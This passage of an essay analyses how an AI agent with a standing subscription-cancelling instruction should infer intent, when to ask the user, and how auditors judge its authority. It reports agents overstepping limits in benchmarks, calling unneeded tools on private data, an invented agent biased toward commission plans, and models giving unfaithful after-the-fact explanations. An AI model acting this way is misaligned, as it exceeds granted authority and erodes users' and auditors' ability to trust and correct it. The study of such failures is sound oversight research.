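The same posteriors also give the probability that she was content in January for the rule to cover the course, which is true if her wishes changed later or if she is reacting to the price. This probability starts at 0.60, falls to 0.45 after the complaint, and rises to 0.61 when she leaves the rule alone, so her two reactions almost cancel out as evidence of what she intended in January.

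The priors therefore matter a great deal:

| Priors for exception, change and price | After the complaint | After both |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.55, 0.27, 0.18 | 0.39, 0.10, 0.52 |
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.69, 0.23, 0.08 | 0.62, 0.10, 0.28 |
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.27, 0.55, 0.18 | 0.21, 0.21, 0.57 |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.18, 0.09, 0.73 |

The complaint favors an exception over the price by three to one, and the unchanged rule favors the price over an exception by four to one. Together they favor the price by only four to three, so whichever explanation was much more probable beforehand remains more probable. An auditor who disagrees with the agent about what happened may have started from different priors, much as the two language models in Ellis and Huang's experiment gave different weight to what people wrote. Writing the numbers down at least makes such differences visible.

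The priors could come from other users. If the company knows how often people who wrote similar rules later added an exception for courses, it can use that rate as a starting point. But she may not resemble those people, and the company would also have to infer from their behavior what they wanted.

### Behavior that fits any preference

Even an agent that could predict everything a user would do in every possible situation couldn't deduce what she wants, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They model a person as a reward function *R*, which scores every action in every situation by how much she wants it, and a planner *p*, which turns those wants into actions and contains all her biases and errors. The agent sees only her behavior, which is *p*(*R*).

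Any reward function can produce any behavior if the planner is strange enough. The table lists five pairs of a reward function and a planner, each of which would lead the user to do exactly what she did in January, February and April and what she will do next.

| What she wants | How she turns wants into actions |
|---|---|
| To save money on things she doesn't need, and to keep learning the language | Fairly sensibly, but she overlooks old rates and puts off lessons |
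| Nothing at all | She does the same things whatever she wants |
| To do exactly what she does, which scores 1, while anything else scores 0 | Perfectly |
| To avoid doing exactly what she does, which scores −1, while anything else scores 0 | As badly as possible |
| The opposite of everything in the first row | By the same method as in the first row, but aiming for the opposite of what she wants |

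Armstrong and Mindermann show that simplicity doesn't favor the first row, although everyone would pick it and would naturally justify the choice by calling it the simplest sensible explanation. They measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any pair that fits her behavior contains enough information to generate that behavior, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest one that just lists what she does. The pairs in the second, third and fourth rows need only that listing program and a few extra lines, so they are among the simplest that fit. The pair in the last row is the first pair with two minus signs added, so its program is hardly any longer than the first pair's.

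The sensible pair is probably longer than the three short ones, because it must specify how strong each of her biases is and when it applies. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this as a conjecture, which they support by pointing out that people disagree about what counts as rational and even change their own minds about it. Their result also assumes a reasonable programming language, since one could invent a language in which the sensible pair has the shortest program.

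More observation wouldn't help, because the proof already assumes that the agent knows her behavior completely. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't remove the problem either. Whatever the agent does, some reward function that fits her behavior makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

People nevertheless infer each other's wants all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behavior. Nobody can derive these from observation alone, but developers can build them into an agent. The calculation about the subscription case depends on several of these assumptions. For example, it assumes that people usually complain about losing things they want, and it assigns zero probability to the idea that she complains only about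 things she is glad to lose.

It may help to look at how someone decides as well as what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player who calls a bet with a very strong hand. She may want the money and be judging the odds from the cards. Or she may want to flatter her opponent by losing, and be judging from his confident manner that he has an even better hand. She makes the same call either way, but through different steps. An observer who could see those steps and knew what each one meant could tell which she wanted. The closest an agent can get to seeing them is the user's own account of her reasoning. To use that account, the agent must assume that she is mostly sincere and knows her own mind fairly well, which is also a normative assumption, but a mild one.

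I think the theorem matters less for the subscription case than the absurd rows of the table suggest, because nobody needs a proof to reject them. A milder version of the problem is harder to dismiss. The user may want to learn the language but keep putting it off, or she may have lost interest and object because she dislikes giving anything up. Both explanations are plausible, and in either case she would stop logging in and complain about the cancellation, so the agent can't learn which is true from more observations of the same kind.

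### When the model is wrong

The assumptions built into a model of a person may be false. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Smitha Milli and colleagues, which found that a wrong model can lead to disastrous decisions made with high confidence. The 63 days without a login could easily have this effect. Suppose that, in a model, someone who values a course skips it on 60% of evenings, someone who doesn't value it skips it on 90%, and evenings are independent. Each skipped evening then multiplies the odds that she doesn't value the course by 1.5, and 63 skipped evenings multiply them by more than 100 billion.

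One cause, such as a busy spell at work, could explain every evening without a login, so it is a mistake to treat the evenings as independent. If one in ten people who value a course go through two months like this, the missing logins can change the odds that the person values it by at most a factor of ten.

An agent may also be wrong about what people do when they are unhappy with a rule. The subscription calculation assumed that the user would probably edit the rule if she wanted an exception. But many people never change their settings, and she may feel that complaining was enough. If the chances that she leaves the rule unchanged are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.9 instead of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.8, an exception becomes the most likely explanation again, at 0.52, and the probability of the price explanation falls to 0.26.

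Leaving out an explanation can matter even more. Suppose there is a 20% prior chance that she minds only that nobody asked her, and we shrink the other priors in proportion. If such a person would complain 90% of the time and leave the rule unchanged 90% of the time, this becomes the most likely explanation after both reactions, at 0.52. The original calculation gave it a probability of zero, so no evidence could have raised it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their method, which they don't expect to work well unless the prior gives some weight to a score close to the true one.

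One response is to consider many more explanations. Most earlier Bayesian methods choose from a fixed list or from simple symbolic goals. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025), which infers what a person wants a robot to do from a few demonstrations, uses short computer programs as its hypotheses, so it can express goals that nobody listed in advance. When a user complains, a language model could similarly suggest causes that its designers had not thought of, though someone would still have to assign each one a probability.

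*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) lists unrealistic models of how people decide as one limitation of training language models on human feedback. Such training treats people's judgments as reflecting a true reward function, with some noise.

The assumption of a true reward function is also doubtful for a single user. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) assumes that the designer implicitly knows the true reward, even if what she writes is wrong. But if Bernheim is right to doubt that people have preexisting preferences to reveal, a probability of 0.39 that the user wanted an exception in January may not correspond to any fact about her. The agent could instead estimate what she would have answered if it had asked her in January, although her answer might have depended on how it worded the question.

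## What the agent should do when the evidence is divided

Just before the agent cancels the language course in April, the course has gone unused for 63 days, and the user hasn't complained because the agent hasn't acted yet. Even if there is no fact about whether she wants an exception, the agent has to decide whether to cancel, since keeping the course costs her 12 dollars a month.

One rule is to follow the instruction literally, which means cancelling. She can predict from her instruction what the agent will do, an auditor can check that it did so, and the agent's choice doesn't depend on its opinion of what is good for her. The rule works badly when her words cover a case she never pictured, such as a price she can't get back after cancelling. It also gives no answer when her words are unclear, and little guidance on an instruction as vague as "keep my spending under control."

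Another rule is to maximize expected value. For each action, the agent multiplies the value of every possible result by its probability and adds these up, then takes the action with the highest total. This accounts for the stakes, so a small chance of losing the old rate can outweigh a good chance of saving 12 dollars. But the probabilities come from a model of the user, and leaving out one explanation of her behavior can change them greatly. The rule also leaves out permission, so if the model implied that she would learn more at a rival school, the agent would enroll her there. The agent should therefore use the rule only to compare actions she has permitted.

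A more cautious rule is to take an option that the user has never passed up for something else in the choices we count as evidence. In the subscription case, that option is pausing, provided she couldn't have paused anything in January. The agent can apply this rule without probabilities, and pausing would still be the answer if we read her later complaint as a choice of keeping over cancelling.

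If she could have paused in January, every option conflicts with a choice she made, so the agent can't use the rule to decide and needs another way to choose between cancelling and pausing. The rule also allows options that nobody has offered her, such as a free version of the course, unless the agent considers only options she has chosen at least once. Pausing could also cost her as much as cancelling if the course withdraws the old rate from anyone who pauses.

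It seems best to combine the rules. Her instruction limits what the agent may do, her past choices can eliminate some options, and estimates of the downsides can help the agent choose among the rest. The agent can also ask her, which needs no new permission and lets her decide, but she wrote the instruction partly to avoid such questions.

### The value of asking

Let *q* be the probability that she wants the course kept. Suppose that if the agent wrongly cancels, she rejoins and pays 6 dollars a month more for a year, or 72 dollars in total. If it wrongly keeps the course, she pays 12 dollars for one more month before she notices. Suppose also that a question takes attention she values at 2 dollars, and that she answers it promptly and correctly.

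The expected loss is then 72*q* for cancelling, 12(1 − *q*) for keeping and 2 for asking. Asking is therefore better than cancelling if *q* is above about 3%, and better than keeping if *q* is below about 83%.

| Probability that she wants it kept | Cancel | Keep | Ask | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $1.44 | $11.76 | $2.00 | Cancel |
| 10% | $7.20 | $10.80 | $2.00 | Ask |
| 60% | $43.20 | $4.80 | $2.00 | Ask |
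| 90% | $64.80 | $1.20 | $2.00 | Keep |

Eric Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) contains an earlier analysis of this kind. It describes software that read a person's email and estimated the probability that she wanted help scheduling a meeting. The software compared the expected value of acting, doing nothing and asking her, and asking was likewise best for a middle range of probabilities.

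The range here is wide enough that the agent doesn't need a very good estimate of *q*. The last section used four sets of prior probabilities, which led to quite different conclusions about why she complained. If we use those priors before the cancellation, and assume she wants the course kept under the "exception" and "change" explanations but not the "price" one, *q* is 40%, 60% or 80%, and the agent should ask in every case.

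If the agent can't ask, it should keep the course when 72*q* is more than 12(1 − *q*), which is when *q* is above 12/84, or about 14%, and cancel it when *q* is lower. This suggests using the same rule if she doesn't reply, unless her silence is itself evidence of what she wants.

The dollar figures are rough, and 72 dollars may be too high. If the course is worth 15 dollars a month to her, she won't rejoin at 18, and losing it costs her 3 dollars a month, or 36 a year. Asking is then better than cancelling if the chance that she wants to keep the course is above about 6%, instead of 3%.

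More generally, suppose the loss is *L* from wrongly cancelling, *K* from wrongly keeping and *a* from asking. Asking is best when *q* is between *a*/*L* and 1 − *a*/*K*. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | Asking is best when *q* is between |
|---|---|
| None | 3% and 83% |
| She can rejoin at the old rate, so wrongly cancelling costs only 3 dollars' worth of effort | 67% and 83% |
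| She wouldn't notice the charge for a year, so wrongly keeping costs 144 dollars | 3% and 99% |
| She gets many questions, so one more costs her 6 dollars | 8% and 50% |
| One more question costs her 11 dollars | Never |
| She gives the wrong answer one time in ten | 5% and 49% |
| The agent asks about ten subscriptions in one message, which costs her 2 dollars in all | 0.3% and 98% |

The agent has less need to ask when a cancellation can be reversed. If she can easily rejoin at the old rate, the agent can cancel without asking unless it thinks she probably wants to keep the course. Making an action reversible can therefore be as useful as improving the estimate of *q*.

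Frequent questions take up more of her attention and may make her answers worse if she starts clicking without reading. At a *q* of 60%, asking costs 2 dollars if she always answers correctly, but 6.80 if she is wrong one time in ten, because some of her mistakes lose her the old rate. Keeping the course costs 4.80, so in that second case the agent should keep it without asking. Combining questions into one message saves attention, though a long list may also lead her to click without reading.

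The calculation also leaves out any resentment at not being asked. If an unannounced cancellation bothers her as much as losing 2 dollars, even when she agrees with it, asking is always at least as good as cancelling silently. For forgotten magazines, she is more likely to mind the questions. Coding agents, at least, seem to ask too little, since Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns in SWE-chat.

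### Vague requests and wider actions

An agent that doesn't ask has to fill the gaps in an instruction itself. In *OVERACT*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) measured how broadly agents interpret requests when they read private data. They wrote 240 requests in areas such as banking, healthcare and smart homes, each in a precise, a moderate and a vague version. They gave seven models six tools for each area, then compared the tools the models called with the smallest set that would satisfy the request.

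The models called almost exactly the tools they needed for precise requests, but about 2.7 times as many for vague ones. The average across all requests was 1.72, or about 0.7 unnecessary calls per request.

The criterion is deliberately strict. A tool counts as needed only if the user's literal words require it, and the researchers settled unclear cases in favor of the smaller set. All three versions of a request have the same set of needed tools, however broad the vague version sounds. For "Give me an update on my finances", the only needed tool is the one that looks up the checking account balance. The agent in the researchers' example also looked up transactions, savings, cards and account details. Many people would expect at least some of that, so part of the 2.7 probably comes from the strict criterion.

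To see how much this matters, the researchers had people judge 340 of the unnecessary calls as if they had made the request themselves.

| Would they have wanted the call? | Precise requests (30 calls) | Moderate requests (105 calls) | Vague requests (205 calls) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0% | 8% | 16% |
| No view either way | 7% | 13% | 20% |
| No | 93% | 79% | 64% |

Even for vague requests, people didn't want most of the extra calls. But they welcomed about one in six, so an agent that always took the narrowest reading would sometimes be less helpful than they wanted.

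The researchers explain the results with a formula like the one for cancelling or keeping the course. If the penalty is *c*⁺ for an unnecessary call and *c*⁻ for omitting a needed one, an agent should call a tool when the chance that it is needed exceeds *c*⁺/(*c*⁻ + *c*⁺). With penalties of 12 and 72, the threshold is again 14%. An agent that treats omissions as much worse than unnecessary calls will call many tools it probably doesn't need. A vague request makes this worse because more tools look relevant. The researchers offer this as an interpretation and don't claim that models work this way internally.

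They also tested several ways of restraining the models. When they told the models to ask one clarifying question if a request was ambiguous, the average number of unnecessary calls fell from 1.72 to 1.09. The models also called only 74% of the tools they needed, but this makes asking look worse than it is, because the benchmark doesn't answer questions and a model that asked one couldn't finish the task. This also explains some of the drop in unnecessary calls.

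Telling the models to state what the user wanted before acting made no real difference (1.74). In a separate test with moderate and vague requests, having models justify each planned call raised the average from 2.28 to 2.42, while having them remove unjustified calls lowered it to 1.74. So an agent that explains why its user would want the course cancelled isn't necessarily being more careful. It also has to be willing to drop the action if the reason is weak.

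Exact lists of permitted tools worked best, but when a list included extra tools, the models used them roughly in proportion to how many there were. The words "any subscription" give similarly broad permission. The study covers only reading data for a single request, so it is indirect evidence about agents that spend money or close accounts on standing instructions.

### What developers tell their models to do

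On 29 October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage that rejects two extremes. A model that only follows instructions literally will fail in cases its users didn't anticipate, while one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" substitutes its own judgment for theirs. The model should consider how the user might respond to information or consequences she has overlooked, and can raise these with her. But it should not treat its prediction of her decision as a decision she has made.

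The Spec also contains new rules on using memories and earlier conversations, which KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) summarizes:

- A request made in one situation is not a lasting preference unless the user says so.
- The model should distinguish what the user said from what it inferred.
- A preference inferred from context never overrides an explicit instruction of equal or higher authority.
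- If something is unclear or sensitive, or an action is costly, the model should state its assumption or ask.

These rules fit the subscription case fairly well. The user's choice to pause in February was about one subscription, so the agent shouldn't turn it into a general rule. The January instruction still applies, but losing the old rate makes cancelling costly enough to justify asking the user.

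The rules also conflict with one result of the cost calculation, that keeping the course without asking is best when *q* is 90%. She has told the agent to cancel, and the 90% is only a prediction that she would make an exception. An agent that silently keeps the course does what the Spec warns against, even if it is probably right. It should at least tell her that it has not followed her instruction and why, so that she can overrule it. If that takes as much of her attention as a question would, the agent may as well ask.

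OpenAI added two principles for agents in September 2025, according to its *Model Release Notes*. An agent should act only within a scope that the user has explicitly or implicitly agreed to, including the costs. It should also prefer reversible actions and disclose irreversible ones. Mowshowitz reports that the October 2026 revision moved the principle on side effects from the highest level of authority to the user level, so a user can now explicitly override it. For example, the user with the language course could tell her agent never to bother her about lost discounts.

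Mowshowitz's main new criticism of the Spec is that many of its new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. This objection seems to apply to an example KIberblick describes, in which an agent pays bills automatically but asks before paying one whose bank details have changed. Almost anyone would want the agent to ask, because changed details are a common sign of fraud. By contrast, nothing about a course unused for 63 days looks suspicious, and the agent would have to look up the price of rejoining to notice a problem. The rule about costly actions also doesn't specify how costly an action must be, and a calculation like the one above could help decide that.

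OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec, so an auditor can't assume that an agent asked before a high-stakes action just because the Spec calls for asking.

Anthropic's equivalent document is a constitution for its Claude models. Askell and Carlsmith write in *Claude's constitution* that they hope it will help powerful AI models embody the best in humanity. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with the Spec's rules of action. If he is right, it should be easier to check an agent against the Spec, but an agent with good judgment may better handle a case like the language course, where the rules leave much open.

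### Changing the instruction after a complaint

If the agent didn't ask and the user complains, the agent has to deal with the cancelled course and decide what to do about the instruction that led to the cancellation.

| Response | When it fits |
|---|---|
| Repair this cancellation and leave the rule | The agent misread her words, or her reasons apply only to this cancellation |
| Add an exception | She would object to other cases of the same kind |
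| Rewrite the rule | She objects to how the rule works in general, for example because it never gives her a say |
| Leave both the cancellation and the rule | She accepts the result, or the decision was good and the outcome unlucky |

Repairing the cancellation is usually more urgent. The course may restore the old rate if someone asks within a few days, whereas the rule won't matter until the next subscription reaches 60 days. The agent can draft a message to the course at once, but it shouldn't rejoin at 18 dollars a month without her permission.

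The main danger in changing the rule is generalizing too far from one complaint. She might want an exception for the language course, for all courses, for anything with an old rate, or for anything she feels guilty about neglecting. She would have made the same complaint in each case, so the agent can't use it alone to choose among them.

An exception that is too broad can be worse than none. In the earlier example of ten subscriptions, the January rule was worth 700 dollars to her. An exception for only the one she would miss raises that to 900. An exception that also keeps five of the nine forgotten ones, at 100 dollars each, lowers it to 400, and dropping the rule lowers it to zero. If the agent can't find out which exception she wants, it may do better to keep the rule as it is and ask about doubtful cases as they come up.

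The agent doesn't need to ask about every case, though. Her complaint makes it more likely that she would want to keep another subscription with an old rate, and wrongly cancelling that would be expensive. The complaint is much weaker evidence that she would want to keep a magazine she could rejoin at the same price. Under the assumptions in the table of changes, the agent can still cancel the magazine without asking unless *q* is above 67%.

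Asking "Do you want the language course back?" is useful, but it covers only that one case. To test the rule, the agent should ask about cases where the possible exceptions would lead to different decisions. Suppose she also has an unused cooking course at the normal price and an unused music service at an old rate. The agent could ask, "Your rule would cancel both of these. Should I cancel both, keep both, or cancel just one?"

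| Her answer | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Cancel both | The exception covers only the language course, if she wants one at all |
| Keep only the cooking course | She wants to exempt courses |
| Keep only the music service | She wants to exempt subscriptions with an old rate |
| Keep both | She wants a broader exception, or no longer wants the rule |

One answer isn't conclusive, because she may just like cooking. If she keeps both, the agent could ask about an ordinary forgotten subscription to see whether she still wants the rule.

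Once the agent has a likely exception, it can show her the new wording and which past decisions it would have changed. If she keeps only the music service, for example, the agent could suggest adding "but ask me first if I couldn't rejoin at the same price" to the January sentence. It could then say, "With this wording, I would have asked you about three of the subscriptions I cancelled last year. Is that what you want?" and list them. If she is happy to have lost all three without being asked, the exception is too broad. Judging these past cases is easier for her than imagining every future one, as she had to do for the January sentence.

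The agent should change the rule only when she accepts the new wording. Until then, it should record "she asked for the language course back" as something she said, and "she wants to keep old rates" as something it inferred. If it stores the inference as her instruction, it may later cite its own guess as evidence of what she told it to do.

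## How an auditor should judge the action afterwards

An auditor who reads the user's record in July knows things the agent could not have known in April, including that she complained and whether she ever went back to the language course. The auditor's verdict could decide whether the agent's maker owes her a refund or has to change the software. While an agent choosing its next step can use everything it knows, an auditor assigning fault has to leave some evidence out, because it would be unfair to blame the agent for ignoring a complaint she hadn't made yet. Intending to leave that evidence out isn't enough, because people rate a decision lower after a bad outcome even when they believe outcomes shouldn't count.

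Courts have faced the same problem with human agents, and American law answers it in detail. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) sets out the main rules. A restatement summarizes the law that judges have made in deciding cases. Courts rely on it even though it isn't a statute, and the Institute reports that the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied this one as the federal common law of agency.

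### Authority at the time of the action

Under the Restatement, an agent has actual authority if it reasonably believes, when it acts, that the principal "wishes the agent so to act", and if that belief accords with what she has communicated to it. Her complaint came after the cancellation, so it can't take away authority that the agent had when it cancelled. A reservation she never communicated can't take it away either. The belief only has to be reasonable, so an agent can be wrong about what she wanted and still have had authority.

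The auditor should judge the action by what the agent could reasonably have thought the user wanted. Her words are the main evidence of that, but not the only evidence. Suppose she had written "cancel everything on this list" and had included her health insurance by accident. A human assistant who cancelled the insurance would struggle to defend that as a reasonable reading, even though the instruction was clear.

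A withdrawal of authority takes effect when the agent has notice of it. Authority can also end before the principal withdraws it, if circumstances arise from which the agent should reasonably conclude that she would no longer agree. A plan to move abroad that she told nobody about does not count. But if the agent booked her flight to a country where people speak the language, an auditor must ask whether it should have realized that the January sentence no longer applied to the course.

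The cancellation could be binding between the user and the course provider even if the agent had broken her instructions. Under the rule of apparent authority, a principal may be bound by an agent's act if the other party reasonably believes the agent has authority and that belief traces back to something the principal communicated. By giving the agent access to her account, the user may have given the provider good reason to accept the cancellation. An auditor who finds that the cancellation was valid still has to decide whether the agent should have made it.

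### Approval after the fact

Suppose that after her complaint the agent oversteps by rejoining the course at 18 dollars a month without asking. If she then says, "Good, leave it like that," the law may treat her reply as ratification. DeMott, in *Ratification*, explains that a principal who ratifies an unauthorized act is bound as if the agent had had actual authority all along. (DeMott was the Restatement's Reporter, the scholar who leads the drafting.)

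Ratification requires more knowledge than authorization does. A principal can authorize very broadly in advance without knowing the details of any particular deal, as in the January sentence. To ratify an act, she has to know all the material facts, and her approval has to identify the act. The Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification*, a model jury instruction, requires a "conscious and affirmative decision" by someone who knows about all the relevant events. If the user wrongly believes that the agent got her back in at 12 dollars, saying "leave it like that" does not ratify what the agent did.

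A user's silence might count as ratification, but only in some circumstances. DeMott mentions cases where earlier dealings would lead the other party to take silence as agreement, and cases where the principal knowingly keeps the benefit of what the agent did. But a principal can keep a benefit without meaning to approve the agent's act. In a 2008 Colorado case, a lawyer settled an injured client's claim for $25,000 without permission and stole the money. The client then recovered $25,000 from a state bar fund for such victims, and the other driver's insurer argued that taking this money ratified the settlement. The court held that the client's actions did not clearly amount to ratification without further investigation of the facts. By the same reasoning, a user who accepts a refund from her agent's maker hasn't thereby approved of the cancellation.

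If the user knew that the agent had been cancelling subscriptions without telling her first, and let it continue without objecting, the agent also had more reason to think she was content with this.

The law lets a principal ratify an unauthorized act afterwards, but it doesn't let her retroactively withdraw authority from an act that was authorized. This seems right for the subscription case, because an agent couldn't safely act on a standing instruction if it were held responsible whenever the principal later changed her mind.

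One drawback of using ratification to measure an agent's conduct is that the principal decides whether to accept the deal after seeing how the market has moved. DeMott compares ratification to an option for this reason. Suppose an agent makes ten unauthorized purchases, and the user gladly keeps seven that turn out to be bargains. An auditor who counts ratified acts as authorized will report only three violations, although the agent acted without authorization all ten times. The better entry for those seven is "unauthorized, later accepted", which lets the seller rely on the sale and still records how the agent behaved.

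The user may also accept an act without forgiving it. If the agent signed her up for a one-year contract and leaving early would cost more than staying, she may keep the contract to limit her loss. Under American law, ratifying the contract for this reason doesn't release the agent from her claims. Those claims don't imply that the agent acted in bad faith, since DeMott points out that many agents who overstep are simply mistaken.

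Countries differ on how long others must wait for the principal's decision. In Germany, the other party can ask her whether she accepts the contract, and if she doesn't reply within two weeks, the law treats her silence as a refusal. An agent that has overstepped could sensibly adopt the same default when it reports what it did, so that an unread message doesn't count as approval.

### Where the analogy with human agents is disputed

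The legal definition of an agent requires both the agent and the principal to consent. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) points out that a human agent agrees to be under the principal's control and that software does not. Desai and Riedl (2025), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, disagree with some legal writers who still want the law to treat software agents much like human ones. They argue that AI agents are fundamentally software, and that it makes more sense to use agency law to specify harms to avoid and goals to meet. Engineers can then meet the goals by other means, such as limiting what an agent can do through the interfaces that connect it to other programs.

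Kolt (2025, *Governing AI Agents*) finds agency law useful for identifying problems, including how much discretion an agent has and whose interests it serves. He is more doubtful about the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement, which may not work on systems that make decisions people can't interpret and operate at great speed and scale. Expecting a lawsuit gives a human agent a reason to be careful, but finding a program at fault changes nothing unless the finding reaches somebody who can alter the program or compensate the user.

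The dispute matters less for an auditor who borrows only the test of authority. That test includes the word "believes", but an auditor can avoid deciding whether software has beliefs by asking what a reasonable reader of the same record would have believed. If the agent's working notes from April include the line "she will probably want this one back", they count against it under any theory of mind, because they show that it had evidence against cancelling and cancelled anyway.

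An auditor applying this test can rely less on the agent's own explanation than a court can. A human agent can explain afterwards what she took an instruction to mean, and the court can weigh her honesty. But a language model asked in July to explain an action from April may produce a plausible account with little connection to what happened, so records from the time are safer evidence.

### Testing agents against a written limit

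AuthorizationBench, in which Zhang and colleagues found that agents overstepped in about a fifth of runs, also judges authority separately from outcome. Each task has an "authorization contract" that lists in advance the actions that would overstep. In one task, the user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. The agent posts a reply containing sensitive code from her account and then reports the correct fix. The benchmark records both that the agent completed the task and that it overstepped.

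The researchers began with 44 documented incidents and varied them to produce the other 242 tasks. The table gives the rates of overstepping for three comparisons.

| Runs compared | Share in which the agent overstepped |
|---|---|
| Overstepping would do direct harm | 17.9% |
| Overstepping would do no direct harm | 20.8% |
| The pressure to overstep came from a planted malicious message | 17.6% |
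| The pressure came from ordinary circumstances | 23.5% |
| The agent consulted the user before finishing | 14.0% |
| The agent did not | 21.6% |

The comparison of harm used 91 pairs of tasks that differed only in what was at stake, and the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.12). The 24 runs of a single scenario aren't independent evidence, and treating every run as if it were would have given a misleading p-value of 0.002. Tasks without direct harm accounted for 37% of the runs in which an agent overstepped, so an auditor who investigates only when something has gone wrong would miss many of these cases.

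In the benchmark, ordinary circumstances led to significantly more overstepping than malicious messages did. Two of these ordinary circumstances resemble the problems of standing instructions. In one, an old instruction still looks applicable although its context has changed. In the other, a standing setting conflicts with a current request. But each run lasted about five minutes at most, so the benchmark can't show what happens to an instruction over three months.

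The odds of overstepping were 40% lower in runs where the agent consulted the user, after adjusting for the model, the software around it, the reasoning effort and the type of task. This doesn't prove that asking prevents overstepping, because the agents decided for themselves when to ask, and they may have asked more in tasks where the limit was easier to see. In 214 of the 313 runs in which an agent both overstepped and contacted the user, the agent contacted the user only after it had first overstepped.

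The simulated user also answers briefly and refuses any proposal that exceeds the limit, whereas a real user might click "yes" without reading. Because its intent is fixed, its reactions can't conflict with what it originally wanted. The benchmark can therefore measure whether agents respect a limit that someone has already set, but it can't test how well anyone infers the limit from an instruction and a later complaint.

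Its method of judging is still useful. A language model read each run and looked for the listed actions. To establish what the agent had sent or written, the model gave most weight to the final saved files, then to the records each application kept when an action reached it, and less to the agent's own closing summary. When a person checked 100 runs, the person and the model agreed on whether the task was complete in all 100 and on whether the agent had overstepped in 97. In one of the three disagreements, the user had asked the agent to send some performance dates to a booking agent, and the agent had added the venue, city, ticket tier and a short memo. Better logs can't settle this kind of disagreement, because the record of what the agent sent was clear and the question was whether "dates" covered it.

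### Whose preferences the agent followed

An auditor may also suspect that an agent stays within its permissions but leans toward something other than its user's interests. *A Revealed Preference Framework for AI Alignment* (Suleymanov, 2026) proposes a way to detect this from the agent's choices. Its Luce Alignment Model distinguishes compliance (how far an agent defers to its principal) from alignment (how similar their preferences are).

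The model assumes that people and AI systems choose with some randomness, and that each option's chance is proportional to its utility. (This is the Luce rule, after the psychologist Duncan Luce.) With probability *α* the agent follows the human's utilities *u*, and otherwise it follows its own utilities *v*. Its chance of choosing *x* from a menu *S* is then

*α* × *u*(*x*) / *u*(*S*) + (1 − *α*) × *v*(*x*) / *v*(*S*),

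where *u*(*S*) and *v*(*S*) are the totals for everything on the menu.

In an invented example, an agent repeatedly decides whether to cancel a subscription, keep it, or switch it to a yearly plan that earns the agent's maker a commission. The user's utilities for these options are 2, 1 and 1, the agent's are 1, 2 and 5, and *α* is one half.

| | Cancel | Keep | Yearly plan | Cancel divided by keep |
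|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Two options** | | | | |
| By her utilities | 2/3 | 1/3 | | 2 |
| By the agent's utilities | 1/3 | 2/3 | | 0.5 |
| What the agent does | 1/2 | 1/2 | | 1 |
| **Three options** | | | | |
| By her utilities | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 2 |
| By the agent's utilities | 1/8 | 1/4 | 5/8 | 0.5 |
| What the agent does | 5/16 | 1/4 | 7/16 | 1.25 |

When the agent can only cancel or keep, it does each equally often. Adding the yearly plan raises the ratio of cancelling to keeping to 1.25, although neither option has changed. The agent picks the yearly plan in most of the choices it makes by its own utilities, but in only a quarter of those it makes by hers. Her utilities therefore determine a larger share of the remaining choices, and she prefers cancelling.

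Under the Luce rule, a single set of utilities would keep the ratio of two options' choice probabilities constant across menus. Suleymanov proves that in his model, if the agent sometimes follows each set of utilities and the two sets differ, the ratio must change with the menu for at least one pair of options. If the ratio is constant for every pair, the agent always follows the user's utilities, never follows them, or has the same preferences as the user.

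If the auditor also has a record of how the user chooses for herself, they can use the model to work out how much the agent defers to her. They can guess a value for *α*, subtract that share of her choice probabilities from the agent's, and compare the remainders across the two menus. When *α* is one half, the remainders for cancelling and keeping are in the ratio 1 to 2 on both menus, as they should be if the rest comes from one other set of utilities. No other value gives the same ratio on both menus. The method fails if the agent's choices match hers exactly, because an agent that shares her preferences then looks the same as one that has quite different preferences but always defers. The deferring agent is riskier, since a small drop in deference could hurt her badly.

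A more basic problem is that an auditor who sees only the agent's choices can't tell which utilities are the user's and which are the agent's. If the labels in the example are swapped, so that the user has the utilities 1, 2 and 5 and the agent has 2, 1 and 1, every number in the "What the agent does" rows stays the same. The user may be a saver whose agent pushes yearly plans, or she may love yearly plans and have an agent that keeps cancelling things. Exchanging *u* and *v* and replacing *α* with 1 − *α* never changes the agent's choices. Suleymanov shows that with at least four options an auditor can usually recover both sets of utilities, and so work out how far they differ, but can't tell which set is the user's.

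Pooling the records of many users makes a shift in the ratio even harder to interpret. If half of a company's users had the first set of utilities and half had the second, an agent that had no preferences of its own and followed each user faithfully would produce the same totals, and the shift would reflect differences among users. People also violate the Luce rule for their own reasons, like the dinner guest who won't take the last apple, so a shifting ratio is at most a reason to investigate further.

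The model requires many repeated choices from different menus, but the subscription case has only one cancellation. The model is therefore more useful for auditing the product than for settling this user's complaint. An auditor would still need evidence from outside the agent's choices to label each set of utilities, and the obvious sources are what users wrote and what they chose for themselves.

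### An audit of the subscription case

The auditor should begin by rebuilding the record as it stood just before the cancellation. It contains the January sentence, the February message with its three options and her reply, the course's usage data, and anything the agent had seen about the price of rejoining. The complaint isn't part of this record, but the auditor can use it as a lead. If she says, "I told you about my trip," someone should look for that message. If it exists, it counts because the agent had it in April, not because she mentioned it in July, and her complaint alone doesn't change the agent's authority.

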